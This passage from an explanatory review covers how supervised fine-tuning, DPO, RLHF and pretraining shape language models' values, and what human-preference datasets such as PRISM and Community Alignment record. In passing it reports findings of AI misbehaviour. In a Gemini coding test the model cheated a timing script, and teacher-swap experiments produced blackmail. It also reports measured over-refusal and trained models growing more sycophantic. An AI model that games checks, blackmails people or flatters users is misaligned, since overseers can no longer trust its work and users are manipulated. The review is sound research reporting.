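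The researchers also suggest that DPO strengthens a model's existing stance but moves the model only partway towards a different one. This fits the results for immigration but not for abortion, where the larger shift was towards opposition. On average, shifts in the two directions differ little in size.

They say that smaller values of DPO's β keep the model closer to the reference model, which reverses the usual relationship. In the standard reading, β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so larger values keep the model closer. For example, for a margin of 1 between the two answers, their log-ratios have to differ by 10 when β is 0.1 but only by 2 when β is 0.5.

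Stance is a narrow measure of values. It doesn't cover honesty or patience, and it ignores reasons, so an answer that opposes the death penalty because courts make mistakes counts the same as one that opposes it because of the cost. Some of the topics, such as "racism", are also odd choices for a scale from support to opposition.

### SFT alone against the finished model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in a commercial model in June 2026. Google DeepMind took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them SFT on Gemini's usual data and nothing else, and compared them with the production versions. The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

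- In ethical dilemmas, another model judged whether Gemini made the wrong decision and whether it noticed that it was in a test.
- Harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful measured unsafe answers and over-refusal.
- In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program, and the test recorded how often it cheated the timing script.
- The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had automatic raters look for unwanted behaviour.

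The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" on all of these. The team had not expected this and now regards SFT as a good stage at which to change Gemini's behaviour.

The team doesn't claim that the finding applies to other companies' models, and notes that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. It also warns that many of the problems the automatic raters flagged in users' prompts are probably false alarms, so the similarity on that test could partly be a similarity in false alarms. The dilemmas were single prompts, so they can't rule out differences that appear only in long conversations. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning produces most of Gemini's safety behaviour.

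### What the teachers pass on

The answers in SFT data usually come from models that have already been through preference training, so neither study shows that preference training matters little for values. GPT-3.5 wrote most of WildChat's replies, and its refusals came from OpenAI's post-training. A base model that learns from WildChat to avoid the subject of immigration is copying behaviour that OpenAI's labellers and researchers influenced years earlier. The model that wrote Alpaca's training answers had also been trained on human rankings.

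The teacher-swap experiments on Gemini support this explanation, because blackmail and confusion about dates depended on which model had written the answers. So does Yang and colleagues' finding that SFT caused most of the rise in social sycophancy. SFT is therefore better described as transmitting values than creating them. A direct test would compare SFT on a teacher's answers to the same prompts before and after the teacher's preference training. Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor the Google DeepMind team ran this test, so the share of a model's values that comes indirectly from older comparison data is unknown.

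The same problem affects a study that seems to give most of the credit to the base model. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from psychology. In one example, an expert has to comment on someone's cake, which the expert privately gives one star out of five. The model picks one of eight phrases for the expert to say, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker.

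Researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with both DPO and PPO, giving eight combinations. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led the models to put more weight on information, and HH-RLHF generally led them to put more on kindness, but the difference between Llama and Qwen persisted whatever the data. However, Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained both models for chat, so the lasting difference could come from the companies' own preference data as easily as from pretraining. All the models also went through SFT on the preferred answers before the DPO or PPO stage that was measured, so some of the datasets' influence may have come during SFT.

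### Values from pretraining

Stronger evidence for the role of pretraining comes from reward models, which developers usually make by adapting an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten well-known reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

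The researchers found the same difference in the chat versions of Llama and Gemma and in the base versions, before any post-training. They also trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, starting from the chat versions. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Training on more comparisons narrowed it further, but the Llama and Gemma reward models became similar only with about 100,000 pairs or more, and one built on Qwen still differed from both with that many pairs.

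One-word answers are an unusual test, and a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on a long reply about tax. But the result suggests that a reward model reflects the pretrained model it was built from as well as what labellers want. Two companies could buy the same labels, train reward models from different pretrained models and end up rewarding somewhat different values. Pretraining therefore affects the outcome of RLHF through the reward as well as through the penalty for leaving the reference model.

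### Training one value at a time

Developers who want to teach a chatbot a particular value need examples of it, and they need to know what else the training will change. Liu and colleagues studied both problems in October 2026. They listed 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties. They then searched six public comparison datasets, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, WildFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a given value than the other. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, with no pair used twice, and found enough for only 49 values.

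Public data does include pairs with a clear difference in values, and the 49 sets contain 196,000 of them. In ordinary training, they're mixed with many others that differ in style or in unrelated values. The remaining 17 values are a harder problem because the data has no such pairs for filtering to find.

Liu and colleagues trained four base models on one value at a time, with DPO on these pairs or with SFT on 5,000 model-written prompts per value. They tested the results on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how often the model acted on a value before training and a′ is how often it did so afterwards, the effect is:

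G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the value gained, or (a′ − a) / a if it lost

Suppose a model follows a value in 60% of scenarios. If the rate rises to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. If the rate instead falls to 30%, it drops by half, so G is −0.5.

Training consistently strengthened the intended value, but it also shifted others. Ranking pairs of values by how similar their descriptions were barely helped predict these shifts, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the ranking and the real effects. Comparing the patterns of internal activity when a model applied each value raised the correlation to 0.45, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Developers who write a constitution therefore can't assume that values that sound related will strengthen each other in training.

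The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then placed a reply that violated those values earlier in the conversation. Models whose six values had similar internal patterns were better at returning to those values (correlation 0.43). This might be a reason to choose a narrow, coherent set of values, but a general-purpose chatbot probably needs some that sometimes conflict, such as honesty and tact.

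Training a chatbot on good values can have unwelcome side effects, as training it for empathy can. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training on a variety of good values made models more validating and sycophantic.

### What comparison datasets can record

Datasets made to improve helpfulness contain few examples about justice or rights. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF into seven categories of value. Of these, 37% concerned seeking information for immediate use, 31% concerned knowledge for its own sake, and 3% concerned justice and the rights of people and animals. According to a classifier trained on these labels, Alpaca-style data and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons lean even more towards information.

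The categories describe a conversation's topic more than the values its answer expresses. For instance, a question about which branch of the US military is largest counts as "wisdom/knowledge". The low figure for justice shows that the subject is rare, which limits what a model can learn about it, but it doesn't show that the raters cared little about justice.

Obi and colleagues also found nearly identical mixes of values in HH-RLHF's preferred and rejected answers, with justice at 1.76% in both. Bhatia and colleagues cite this as support for a small value gap, but the evidence is weak. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so it may have missed that reply in many long conversations.

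A dataset can record a preference about values only if the answers being compared differ in values, and answers from current models often don't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that people's preferences vary far more than the answers of many leading models, even on dimensions that match common political divides. If every answer is secular and individualist, a religious rater's choice can't show whether they would prefer a religious one. The paper introduces Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset in which people compare deliberately varied answers from a model.

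*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the PRISM project collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people. Participants first wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave and filled in a survey about themselves. They then held conversations with models about anything they liked, their values, or a subject on which people in their community disagree. In the opening turn, each person rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations. Its participants came from 75 countries and are a broader group than the usual contractors, but they do not represent the world because the sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

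*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that people in Community Alignment only pick the best of four answers. The dataset's advantage is that several people sometimes judge answers to the same prompt, so we can see directly where they disagree. About 2% of the time, users start from a ready-made prompt for this purpose.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared these and five other datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They represented the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers, and trained a small network to break it down into 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then described each feature. The answers in PRISM's pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Those in Community Alignment's pairs differed more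 in content, such as whether they recommended budget or luxury options. Asking one model for varied answers therefore produced more varied content than collecting answers from 21 different models.

They then estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after correcting for its length. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare models.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
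|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

HH-RLHF's raters and LMArena's visitors prefer nearly opposite responses to harmful requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly finds that arena data, unlike PRISM and one other dataset, gives little or no reward for being less harmful. Developers often mix such datasets, so their models train on conflicting preferences. Relabelling can partly fix this conflict. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37% with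 no loss in general performance.

Participants in PRISM disliked both definite opinions and a refusal to give any, and they preferred answers that gave real information in a neutral tone. This matters for the neutral models in *Value Drifts*, because a chatbot that learned from WildChat to avoid the subject of abortion would get a neutral score from GPT-4o but a poor one from many of these people.

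These are correlations, and some are easy to misread. People in Community Alignment may just have asked for gift or holiday ideas and found advice about sustainability irrelevant, so the figure for sustainability doesn't show that they oppose protecting the environment.

### Averaging people who disagree

Most preference training treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, singles out PRISM for making that disagreement something to study. The choice between these approaches matters most when raters disagree because they want different things.

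Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer that supports some policy and 40% prefer one that opposes it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores that fit these choices best differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot that best balances this reward against the penalty for leaving the reference model then has these odds of giving the majority's answer:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

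If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, although only 60% of people wanted it. With β at 1, it would match the 60/40 split. Real training usually stops before reaching this theoretical optimum, but it moves in the same direction. Collecting more data doesn't help because the reward model has already learned the split correctly.

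Choices between two answers also don't show how strongly people prefer one over the other. If six people rate answer A 60 out of 100 and answer B 55, and four others rate A 5 and B 90, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average rating is 38 and B's is 69. PRISM's scores preserve this information, at least if one person's 60 means roughly the same as another's. *MixDPO* (2026) builds differences in the strength of preferences into the training loss and tests this on PRISM and Community Alignment, and on HH-RLHF for comparison, where people's preferences are more alike.

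In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned PRISM's profiles into 23,763 test questions and found substantial differences between countries and social groups that a model's overall score hides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching users' stated preferences in 79% of cases. But GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers, and the seven "values" include fluency, creativity and factuality. Two people who want fluent, factual answers can still disagree about abortion, so these scores mostly measure whether a model adapts to the kind of answer a user likes.

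The obvious alternative to averaging is to train for each person separately. Kirk and colleagues tested this by inviting 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later to compare four versions of Llama 3.1:

- the ordinary chat model
- the same model with a description of the user in its prompt (for some participants, a larger Llama)
- a model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together
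- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each person, which the software adds before the prompt

The last of these minimises a weighted sum of two DPO losses:

L = α × (loss with the person's own code) + (1 − α) × (loss with a code shared by everyone)

The shared code lets the model serve people it has no ratings from. Participants talked to all four models without knowing which was which. They preferred both of the trained models to the other two, but adding personal codes improved only slightly on pooled ratings.

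This is the best evidence for averaging, because it comes from the people whose preferences the model had learned. It suggests that people reward many of the same things in a chatbot. But PRISM has only about five conversations per person, which may be too few to learn how someone's preferences differ from other people's. The pooled model could also adapt to people through their questions, since people who ask different questions tend to want different things. Many of PRISM's pairs of responses differed in style rather than values, so the ratings may have contained little information about the disagreements that matter most.

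The trained models had also become more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations that lasted a few minutes, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over months. Both pooled and personal training produced these traits, so they don't clearly favor either method.

One risk of personalisation is that a chatbot may learn to repeat each user's politics back to them. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only chosen features. In their analysis of Community Alignment, a few examples from each person improved predictions of that person's later choices. A developer could use this to give someone paragraphs instead of bullet points without also tailoring the chatbot's account of immigration. Someone would still have to decide which preferences are matters of taste, and people disagree about that too.
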